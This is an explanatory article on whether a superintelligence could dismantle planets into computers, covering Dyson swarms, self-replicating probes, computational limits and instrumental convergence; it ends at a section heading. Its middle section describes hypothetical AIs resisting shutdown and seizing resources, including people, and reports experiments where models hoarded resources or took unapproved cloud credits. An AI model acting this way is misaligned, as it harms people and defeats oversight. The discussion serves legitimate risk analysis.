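# Could a superintelligence convert the universe into computers? Matter, the speed of light and the long-run future

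## What does it mean to turn matter into computers?

Matter conversion is hypothetical engineering in which machines take apart planets or other bodies and rebuild them as computers, energy collectors or more machines. Physicists began writing about it in the middle of the twentieth century, as something that aliens might already have done. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) later took it up because a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every kind of thinking, would still need hardware, which takes matter and energy. Earth has little of either compared with the rest of the solar system. Jupiter has about 300 times Earth's mass, and less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth.

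Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, or a machine that can make a copy of itself from raw rock. The literature consists of calculations about what they could do and arguments about whether they would do it.

### From one AI to other galaxies

The scenario begins with an AI that gains control of industry. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists abilities that might help it do so, including hacking, researching new technology and earning money. The AI would not need them all at the start, since great skill at AI research might let it develop the others. The scenario also does not require the AI to seize power. Owners or governments might hand over the factories willingly, and the physics of what follows would be the same.

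The AI then builds machines that build more of themselves. If every factory can build another, the number of factories grows exponentially, and after 40 doublings one factory has become about a trillion. This is the main reason anyone takes planet-sized projects seriously. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on spreading between galaxies, argues that scale by itself is not an insurmountable obstacle for anyone who has time, energy and equipment that makes more equipment.

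Once it has enough machines, the AI starts dismantling the planets. Mercury is the usual first candidate because it is small and close to the Sun. The AI uses some of the material to build a Dyson swarm, which is many separate collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. It also turns some into computronium, matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows.

Finally, the AI sends out self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, the part that does the copying, from the whole probe, which also includes the rockets that slow it down on arrival. They note that a ship with human couples, life support and an onboard factory would also count as a self-replicating probe, although it would weigh thousands of tons. The small robotic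 version is attractive because the sender only has to launch a seed, and the rest comes from the target system. An expanding civilisation is any society or AI that spreads outward like this and takes control of the resources it reaches, whether or not it began with humans.

Computronium is the best possible computing device for a given amount of matter, according to Fox's *Computronium*, an entry on the AI safety site Alignment Forum. It is the easiest of these terms to misread, because it sounds like a substance. Nobody knows what the device would look like, but the physicist Max Tegmark reasons in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) that it must be less ordered than a rigid solid, in which nothing interesting changes, and more ordered than a liquid or a gas. Its smallest parts could be quite simple, because a device that performs a few elementary logic operations can, with enough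 time and memory, run any program that any other computer can run. Its performance also has a limit, which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated for a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000).

### An AI that computes pi

Suppose a superintelligence's only task is to compute and record as many digits of pi as it can. The digits never end, so the task is never finished. Each decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits to store. The densest memory that Armstrong and Sandberg can reasonably imagine is a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom serve as ones and zeros, which would hold 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits per gram. One gram would therefore store about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> digits, after which the AI would need another gram. It would also need more processors, and more energy to run them, to keep computing more digits. Any atom not yet part of the computer could help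 with this goal, including the atoms in oceans, cities and people, so the AI could have a reason to take them without bearing anyone ill will.

The older version of this thought experiment used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Fox describes an AI that converts all available mass to computronium in order to settle it. An AI-assisted proof settled the question in November 2026, which exposes a weakness in the example. An AI can finish a proof, and might need far less computing than feared to do so, but it can never finish calculating the digits of pi.

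Fox argues that the reasoning also applies to many other goals, provided that more computing power helps with the goal and that making computronium doesn't use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better elsewhere. Calculating pi meets both conditions almost without limit. An AI looking after a forest would soon violate the second if it converted the matter around it, because that matter includes the trees, but it might still have reason to convert Mercury. The pi example therefore shows the reasoning in its simplest form, but it is little evidence of how common such goals would be.

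### Where the ideas came from

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could, in theory, reproduce. He designed a pattern that could construct a copy of itself in a cellular automaton, an imaginary grid of cells in which each cell changes its state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the work after von Neumann's death. The result removed a logical objection to self-copying machines, but did not show how to build one out of metal and rock.

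Stories from the 1930s already described civilisations re-engineering their planetary systems for energy, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. In June 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson quantified the idea in a one-page report, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. He wrote that the supplies of matter and energy ultimately limit a technical species, and that in our solar system these limits are the mass of Jupiter and the output of the Sun. He argued that using both was not absurd. Industry that grows by 1 percent a year expands a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10<sup>44</sup> ergs (10<sup>37</sup> joules), which is what the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, the planet's material would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough for living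 space and machinery.

Dyson's practical aim was to give astronomers something to look for. Such a structure would hide its star from view but would have to re-emit the star's energy as heat, so astronomers could search for it in the infrared even if its inhabitants had no wish to talk. He took the construction itself lightly, and in 2008 called it "a little joke", as Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) recalls. Slides from the SETI Institute (2018) describe the proposal as a loose collection of objects on independent orbits, so "swarm" is the better word. The solid shell that readers often picture would be a poor design, because the star's gravity would not hold it centred and any knock would set it drifting.

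Dyson wanted room for living beings, but the idea of filling that room with computers came separately from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli built machines to run cellular automata like von Neumann's. They started from the principle that each piece of matter acts directly only on its surroundings. In *CAM-8*, Margolus (1993) argued that computers can reach the greatest density of computation that physics allows only if they are laid out the same way, with simple identical elements that exchange data with their neighbours. The prototype contained about as much hardware as a cheap workstation of the day and could update some three billion cells a second.

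Tegmark credits the pair with the word "computronium". It appeared in a Science News headline in February 1990 (*Computronium*), so its usual date of 1991 is slightly late. The related phrase "programmable matter" does date from 1991, according to Chen in a report for the American Physical Society. In the fullest early description, *Crystalline Computation* (1998), Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystal-like arrays of identical elements. Identical parts are easier to design, build and test, and any irregularity that a problem needs can go into the program. Margolus wrote that a small chunk with molecule-sized elements would outdo all the computers then in the world combined.

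Futurists extended the idea from a small chunk of matter to whole planets. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already imagined a civilisation that spreads outward from the Sun and turns lifeless matter into mind. By 1998 "computronium" was in use on the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, and when a reader asked who had coined it, Leitl (1998) pointed to Margolus. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a reason to build bigger computers in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In a passage that the philosopher Clément Vidal quotes in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Kurzweil argues that a computer's power depends on its mass and its efficiency, so once efficiency reaches its limit, only more mass will increase that power.

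Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought this material to a wide audience as a question about risk. Bostrom also directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed on 16 April 2024 (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). Armstrong and Sandberg wrote their paper there, and the philosopher Toby Ord later calculated there how far an expansion could go. Several of the central calculations therefore come from a few colleagues who read one another's work and advised one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

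### Scales of energy and distance

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about four trillion watts, roughly what humanity used at the time. Type II uses the output of a Sun-like star, and Type III uses that of about 100 billion such stars. Ventura (2026) explains in *The Kardashev Scale Doesn't Describe Aliens. It Describes Us* that Carl Sagan raised Type I to ten quadrillion watts in a decimal version of the scale in 1973, and that humanity, at some 19 trillion watts, now scores about 0.73 on that version.

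Distance matters as much as power, because no signal travels faster than light. The table shows how long light takes to cross regions of very different sizes. The largest is the affectable universe, the region that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts its radius at 16.5 billion light-years. That is a comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of space by using how far apart things are today.

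| Region | Distance across | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 12,700 km | 0.04 seconds |
| Solar system, to the orbit of Neptune | 9 billion km | a little over 8 hours |
| Milky Way | about 100,000 light-years | about 100,000 years |
| Affectable universe (Ord) | 33 billion light-years, comoving | no finite time |

The last entry is a result of space expanding at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves Earth today gets ever closer to the edge of that region but never reaches it. Fewer than 5 percent of the galaxies astronomers can observe lie inside the region.

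### Permitted, buildable, likely

A claim that machines could take Jupiter apart may mean that known physics permits it, that someone could actually build the machines, or that it will happen. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence. Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. This strongly supports the first claim because the estimate depends on little more than Jupiter's mass and the law of gravity, but it doesn't include a method for lifting the material.

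Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits to be built without claiming that anyone can build it today. The method is also meant to identify what future engineers could plausibly build, but they write that judging when, how or whether a machine could be built is much harder than checking that it is compatible with physics. They deal with this difficulty by assuming that people will eventually be able to do under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated.

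The first of these has real support. Bacteria copy themselves and an acorn grows into a tree that makes more acorns, so self-replication on a small scale is plainly possible. But an acorn has soil, air and water to work with, while a probe would probably land on an asteroid. It is also uncertain how heavy a replicator would have to be. The paper's working model weighs 30 grams, but its upper limit, from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, is 500 tons, about 17 million times as much.

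Whether this is likely to happen is a separate question. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humanity strongly wants to colonise the universe. They concede that such a strong focus on one goal is socially improbable, though a rich enough civilisation might manage it with spare resources. They also argue that most of the technologies they rely on have substitutes, so if one rocket design fails, another may work. That is a fair reply to doubts about engineering, but it doesn't address whether anyone would want to go.

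Even careful writers slide from describing what is possible to predicting what will happen. Dyson said he did not argue that his scheme "is what will happen in our system", but a few paragraphs later he wrote that one should expect population pressure to drive any intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. Kardashev assumed that energy use would keep growing by 1 percent a year and calculated that it would match the output of a star in about 3,200 years and that of a galaxy in about 5,800. As Ventura objects, such dates don't account for how to make the equipment, where to find the materials or how to keep a society together long enough to finish. The galactic date also has a physical problem, because even light can cross only a small part of the Milky Way in 5,800 years.

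## Why would an AI want more than one planet?

Kardashev assumed that a civilisation's energy use would keep growing. Writers on AI have tried to explain why a superintelligence would keep using more. They argue that matter and energy help with almost any aim, so an AI would seek them whatever else it was trying to do, even without greed, curiosity or a growing population. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it seeks because it helps with other aims. The claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence.

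### From any goal to more resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the word "drives" for behaviours that an advanced AI would show unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being unplugged, because an unplugged robot plays no chess, and it would try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016) reduces the last point to a conditional: if good chess is your goal and more resources help you play better, you should try to get more. Several premises have to hold before this seemingly obvious conditional leads to other planets.

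The AI must have a goal and reliably take the actions that best serve it. Omohundro expects self-improving AIs to come close to behaving this way whatever their design, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for trips without ending up better off, so an AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to fix such preferences. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure, since an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies has little to gain from fixing them. The premise is therefore plausible for AIs built to pursue goals, but it doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

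The argument also assumes that an AI's intelligence doesn't determine its final goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. If this is right, a superintelligence would not necessarily outgrow material wants. However, the thesis only concerns which goals are logically possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce.

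The extra resources must also be useful to the AI. Bostrom points out that their value depends on technology. People have little use for an asteroid, but an AI with mature technology could turn one into computers, backups, defences or living beings, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

Finally, the resources must be worth the effort of acquiring them. Bostrom relies on self-replicating probes here, since the AI would need only one successful launch. An agent without that technology may not find expansion worthwhile, so the fact that people have stayed on Earth is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. If all the premises hold and the AI has no serious rivals, Bostrom expects a sphere of machinery to grow until the expansion of space carries the remaining matter out of reach.

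Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions and define an agent's score as the sum of the values it places on each region's state. Some actions in a region yield more resources than they use, and the agent can use the surplus elsewhere. For a region the agent cares little about, *u* is the best total score it can reach in all the other regions without that region's resources, and Δ is the largest difference that the region's own state can make to its score. If the region's resources would raise the score elsewhere above *u* + Δ, every optimal plan takes them. If the agent is completely indifferent to the region, Δ is zero and any improvement elsewhere is enough.

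This also means that, in the model, the far greater energy available in space would not by itself protect Earth. A region is safe only if the agent values it enough or would use more resources stripping it than it would gain. But the agent in the model always finds the best possible plan, which no real machine can do, and the only rivals it faces are ones whose behaviour it can predict. The theorem shows which assumptions lead to the conclusion, but not that a real AI would satisfy them.

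### An AI that cares only about home

An AI that computes pi would want more matter because its task never ends. Bostrom's hardest case is a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet.

Bostrom argues that an AI whose goal concerned only its home planet would still harvest other stars. It could use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways to use the resources at home, and it could build ever stronger defences around the planet. The thousandth star would surely add less to either project than the first. But each further star takes less effort to harvest once probes copy themselves, so even a tiny benefit might justify the next one. Past a certain distance, the expansion of space would prevent anything from coming back, so an AI with a purely local goal would gain nothing there.

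Defence seems the stronger of these motives. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the same paper that more calculation is useless once it can no longer change a decision, and an AI with a single planet to manage might well reach that point. It would find it much harder to be certain that no stronger attacker exists. But any distant base could itself turn against the home planet, and an AI that cares only about home would have to count that risk against building one.

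### Useful things that agents don't pursue

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An AI with several goals could likewise refuse to pursue one at the expense of the rest. Thorstad argues that anyone claiming AI threatens humanity must show that it would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and that the usual arguments don't show this.

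This is a good objection to the claim that an AI would dismantle an inhabited Earth, but a weaker one to the claim that it would dismantle Mercury, which has no inhabitants. An AI with ordinary moral scruples might be willing to take apart lifeless planets, unless it also valued them as they are.

A separate dispute is whether an agent with randomly chosen goals would seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds, using decision theory, that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but does not accept that it would generally seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim that such agents would seek power. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that agents with random goals are more likely to choose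 it under some definitions of "wider". Many real choices can't be ranked this way because different agents want different kinds of power. The prediction is much firmer for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about nearly anything can achieve almost any goal. A superintelligence without rivals would be in that position, so the theory is most informative about the case that matters here.

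Experiments on existing AI models test for such behaviour on a small scale. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven leading models administer a simulated Linux computer and looked for behaviour such as hoarding resources and resisting shutdown. Over 2,800 tasks, each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5 percent. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models workplace tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team without approval, and the models took it in 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs. When the official route was impossible, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model is seeking reward by changing what it believes its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes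 to match. These experiments provide little evidence about cosmic aims, because the tasks are short and the resources at stake are things like credits, permissions and processor time. *SysAdmin* also counts only what a model takes beyond the needs of its task, so it would not classify an AI as power-seeking for filling the solar system with computers on its owner's orders.

### Goals with limits

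An AI might keep acquiring resources even if its goal can be fully satisfied. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still have miscounted, so it could gain a little by checking, then checking again with better equipment. It would go on acquiring resources for these checks as long as nothing else had a higher expected value. But if the probability that it is wrong is already only one in a billion, another check can improve its chances by a billionth at most, and even a very slight preference for saving energy would outweigh that. A satiable goal therefore leaves so weak a reason to expand that a small design choice could prevent expansion.

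An AI might also care less about the future than about the present. Bostrom accepts that a high enough discount rate could stop it from developing probes at all. Once it has them, discounting matters less, because it reduces the weight of the resources a future launch would use as well as the benefit. The benefit is still discounted further for the delay after launch, which Bostrom treats as a constant factor. This factor is mild for nearby stars. At 1 percent a year, a benefit that comes ten years after launch loses about a tenth of its value. But the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, and over that many years the same rate divides the benefit by a number more than 10,000 digits long. An AI with an ordinary degree of impatience could therefore spread from star to star through its own galaxy and never send anything to another.

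Aversion to risk could make an AI more or less likely to expand. Bostrom suggests that an AI unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make a breakup more likely or more damaging. Self-copying machines with their own factories are an obvious candidate. Tarsney adds that in a world of many powerful agents, seeking power is dangerous and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life. Yet a cautious agent also wants backups and defences. An agent that Tarsney calls "easy to please" finds most outcomes nearly perfect, and would want power mainly to protect itself against the few terrible ones.

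Designers could also build in a limit. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", which accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this alone would be safe, because one good-enough plan is to build a second, powerful AI without the limit. More directly, designers could give the AI a final value that forbids expansion. Bostrom lists such values among the reasons an unrivalled superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped. Tarsney observes that someone who knew nothing about an AI's preferences would have no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, but designers don't choose those preferences at random. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to infect everyone with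 tumours to speed up the research. A stated refusal is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, but it suggests that people also know how to build AIs that are less single-minded than the machines in these thought experiments.

### One expansionist among many

Armstrong and Sandberg consider whole civilisations, in which different groups want different things, rather than a single AI. They give five reasons to expect that some part of a civilisation would expand.

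The most obvious reason is that some groups want to settle space. Armstrong and Sandberg give the examples of space enthusiasts, certain religious groups, and utilitarians who would like to fill the universe with things of value. Criminal or oppressed groups might leave to escape a dominant power. If they flew fast enough towards the edge of the reachable universe, the expansion of space would prevent anyone who set out later from catching them. Rulers who wanted to stop either kind of departure would have to get there first, and might cover most of the universe with what Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes", even if they had no other use for it.

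Their other two reasons don't depend on internal disagreement. A civilisation around a few stars could lose everything to a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst, and one that occupies a single galaxy could destroy itself in a war, so spreading out improves its chance of survival. A civilisation might also expand to pre-empt its rivals. Even if it were content to leave the universe empty, it might fear that others would take the resources and use them against it. If its rivals reason the same way, each has a reason to expand first, and launching takes few resources.

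Only some of these motives lead to converting matter. Settlers and utilitarians would want the material itself, but police probes would need only enough equipment to keep watch and, as Armstrong and Sandberg note, could stay unobtrusive. Three or four of the five motives could therefore fill the universe with machines and leave nearly every planet intact. The case for pre-emption is weaker than Armstrong and Sandberg make it sound. A probe sent as a precaution might start the conflict it was supposed to prevent, and Bostrom writes that nobody yet fully understands how superintelligences would reason about rivals whose existence is uncertain.

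The list is persuasive because only one motive has to succeed, and only in one group. The physicist Olson (2020) points out in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that a civilisation stays at home only if everyone agrees to, because a single decision to launch one fast, self-copying spacecraft is enough to begin expansion. If a civilisation contains 1,000 groups able to launch, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wanting to, the probability that none of them does is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000.

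The futurist Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, denies that motives would vary in this way. Smart's transcension hypothesis is that advanced minds everywhere turn inward, into ever smaller and denser hardware, until they live in something like a black hole. *The transcension hypothesis*, a 2012 paper, likens this to the growth of an embryo, where certain outcomes are predictable even though the details differ. Civilisations that stay in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", and very rare. Smart argues mostly by analogy and leaves the proof to a future science of networks. Computer chips have shrunk for decades, but people have responded by building bigger data centres.

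Even if Smart is largely right, expansion could still happen. A mind that cares only about its own dense interior has a local goal, so Bostrom's argument about distant defences applies to it too. And if even one civilisation in a thousand launches self-copying probes instead of turning inward, they could fill the space that the others left empty, unless one of the others stops them.

This reply works only if many decision-makers act independently. If one superintelligence controls everyone who could launch a probe, the 1,000 chances in the example become one, and the probability that nobody leaves rises from 1 in 23,000 to 99 percent. A million copies of the same AI would not add independent chances, because copies with the same goals would probably make the same choice. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that a civilisation could stay at home if everyone able to prevent expansion wanted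 to, and that the programming of its probes might come from a single decision-maker and never change. An AI with that much control could stop settlers and fugitives from leaving, so their motives would not matter. It would still have reasons to expand, such as insurance against disasters and the threat of rivals from elsewhere, but whether it acted on those reasons would depend on its goals.

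## How much computing can matter and energy do?

An AI that kept adding computers would eventually reach limits that no better design could remove, because they follow from thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and gravity. Some apply to heat, others to speed or memory. Some of these limits allow far more computing than anyone could build.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. This minimum is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

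The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the difference between the two cases must survive somewhere else. If the computer doesn't keep it in another bit, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that a logical operation doesn't have to release heat unless it loses information, although von Neumann had guessed that every operation must. An AND operation loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, while the input of a NOT operation can always be worked out from its output.

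Experimenters have come close to the limit. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, describes a test in which Bérut and colleagues pushed a microscopic bead into one of two wells and approached the minimum as they slowed the operation down. Gurses puts one switching event in a modern commercial logic gate at 6.5 × 10<sup>-16</sup> joules, more than 200,000 times the limit at 300 K. A ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins in living cells, uses only about 32 times *kT* ln 2 for each bit of its instructions. The comparison is loose, since copying instructions has no strict minimum energy requirement, but it shows that molecular machines can work reliably on very little energy.

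### Speed and storage

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations per second. Dividing the same energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs proportionally slower.

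The older Bremermann's limit is *mc*²/*h* bits per second for a mass *m*, where *h* is the Planck constant. This is about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for each kilogram, exactly a quarter of what the Margolus–Levitin formula allows. The biophysicist Hans Bremermann derived it differently, and critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, quotes Landauer's complaint about people who scribble such formulas over lunch: "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Bremermann's number is still cited mainly because it is close to the later, proven one.

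The most general limit on storage is physicist Jacob Bekenstein's bound. A region of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits. Sandberg restates this as 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre could then hold up to 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits, and a single proton about 44. Black holes reach the bound, but Sandberg points out that it is far higher than anything else can achieve. By an ordinary thermodynamic count, the same one-litre ball could hold only 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits if its kilogram consisted entirely of light.

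Real materials hold much less information. A design by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler marks each bit with a hydrogen or fluorine atom on a carbon chain. It needs about ten atoms per bit, including the reading equipment, which gives about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per cubic centimetre. Sandberg also considers the crushed matter inside white dwarf stars, where a pattern of two carbon isotopes could store 10<sup>29</sup> bits in the same space. It is much less clear whether such matter could also process information.

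### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy, from *E* = *mc*², is 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, so it could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

The calculation assumes that all this energy goes into computing. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all of it is in the mass of the particles and isn't used for computing. To use that energy and all the available memory, the laptop would have to turn its whole mass into radiation at about 590 million kelvins. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. A one-kilogram black hole could in principle compute at the same rate, but it would evaporate after about 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds.

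Errors would be as hard to handle as the heat. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would require 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, to flow through an object that fits on a desk. The figure of 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> is an upper limit rather than a forecast of what a kilogram of computronium would do.

The ceiling may also be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers it by a factor of a thousand for a computer that works in parallel and a billion for one that takes its steps in sequence. This dispute hardly affects computers made of atoms. For those, Lloyd estimates that each of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> nuclei in a kilogram could hold one bit that changes 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, which gives 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. According to Sandberg, changing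 the bits any faster would take enough energy to break the chemical bonds. The gravitational argument reduces that total to 10<sup>39</sup> at worst. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is therefore the better guide to what matter conversion might achieve, although it still assumes near-perfect control over every atom.

### What the Sun could pay for

The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. A Dyson swarm that used all of that power to erase bits at 300 K, with perfect efficiency, could erase about 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> per second. By Gurses's count, today's logic gates could switch 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> times per second if they used humanity's whole energy supply. The swarm could perform about 10<sup>19</sup> times as many operations. The Sun's greater power accounts for a factor of 20 trillion, and perfect efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of about 500,000.

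The astronomer Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, did the sum more carefully. No engine can turn all the sunlight into useful work. The best possible fraction is 1 − *T*/*T*<sub>\*</sub>, where *T* is the temperature of the swarm's radiating surface and *T*<sub>\*</sub> that of the star's. On the other hand, radiation carries away a third more entropy, or disorder, than the simple formula assumes. For a star of luminosity *L*, the greatest number of erasures per second is

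(4/3) × *L*/(*kT* ln 2) × (1 − *T*/*T*<sub>\*</sub>).

For the Sun at 300 K this gives about 1.7 × 10<sup>47</sup>, so the simple division is good enough for most purposes.

Either way, a colder swarm can erase more bits with the same power. Refrigerating the processors would not help, because pumping their heat up to a warm radiator would take at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves. The radiating surface itself has to be cold, and the power it radiates per square metre falls with the fourth power of temperature. A surface at a tenth of the temperature therefore needs 10,000 times the area, or a sphere 100 times as wide, to radiate the same power. Baghram (2024), in *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the radius for a Sun-like star as 1.7 times the Earth–Sun distance at 300 K and 170 times at 30 K. The 3 K row below uses Gurses's formula, which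 allows for the faint microwave radiation that fills space.

| Temperature of the surface | Bits erased per second | Radius (Earth–Sun distance = 1) | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 1.7 | half an hour |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10<sup>48</sup> | 170 | 2 days |
| 3 K | 1.3 × 10<sup>49</sup> | about 30,000 | almost a year |

Increasing the number of erasures tenfold makes signals take a hundred times as long to cross the swarm, which matters if the whole swarm is meant to think as one mind. Nothing can currently radiate away its heat at a temperature below that of the microwave background, 2.7 K, but a civilisation could wait for the universe to cool.

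Cold swarms also need a lot of material. Wright finds that computation grows only with the fourth root of mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20 percent. A shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth. A shell at 170 times that distance, made from all the Sun's planets (about 450 Earth masses), would be less than a fifth of a millimetre thick. Wright concludes that Dyson spheres would probably be small and warm, and that anyone with only a little material should place it as close to the star as it can survive.

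In *Slysh haloes*, Garrett (2026) accepts this arithmetic but doubts that mass would be the scarcest resource. A long-lived civilisation might care more about computations per joule than per kilogram, and it could make thin films from the icy debris that already orbits far from its star. Garrett pictures a sparse swarm at 5 to 28 K that uses only a small fraction of the starlight.

The two views describe different stages of construction better than they describe different builders. While most of the starlight still escapes, a new panel adds more computation near the star than far away. Once the swarm catches nearly all the light, the builder can only increase computation by moving the panels outward, where they run colder. An AI in a hurry would probably build warm panels near the star first, and might never find the slow second stage worthwhile.

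### Shells within shells

In 1999 Robert Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* proposed a computer made of shells around a star, nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs hot on direct starlight, and each further shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, so the computer uses the same starlight several times. Bradbury estimated that this "Matrioshka brain" could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second on 10<sup>26</sup> watts, assuming each operation uses 10<sup>-16</sup> joules, the figure for a mechanical nanocomputer that Drexler had designed.

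Wright shows that nesting shells gains nothing if the computers work at the Landauer limit. Apart from constants, a single shell at temperature *T*<sub>2</sub> can perform 1/*T*<sub>2</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>\*</sub> computations. If an inner shell is added at a higher temperature *T*<sub>1</sub>, it performs 1/*T*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>\*</sub>, which leaves 1/*T*<sub>2</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>1</sub> for the outer one. The *T*<sub>1</sub> terms cancel, so the total equals what the outer shell could have done alone. With realistic engines, which waste some energy at each stage, inner shells reduce the total. They would also need their own navigation and maintenance.

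For computers that work far above the limit, however, output depends on how much energy they get and hardly at all on how cold they are. Since energy is conserved, the star's full power passes through every shell, and each successive shell can extract more work from it at a lower temperature. In Wright's example, five shells between 1,000 K and 10 K extract 3.56 times the star's output as work, while a single shell can extract only slightly less than the star's output.

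Bradbury's processors fall under this exception because they would use about 35,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 K. The design therefore suits inefficient computers, but nesting increases their output less than fourfold, while better processors could increase it by a factor of thousands. A superintelligence would have good reason to improve the processors before building a second shell.

### Computing without erasing

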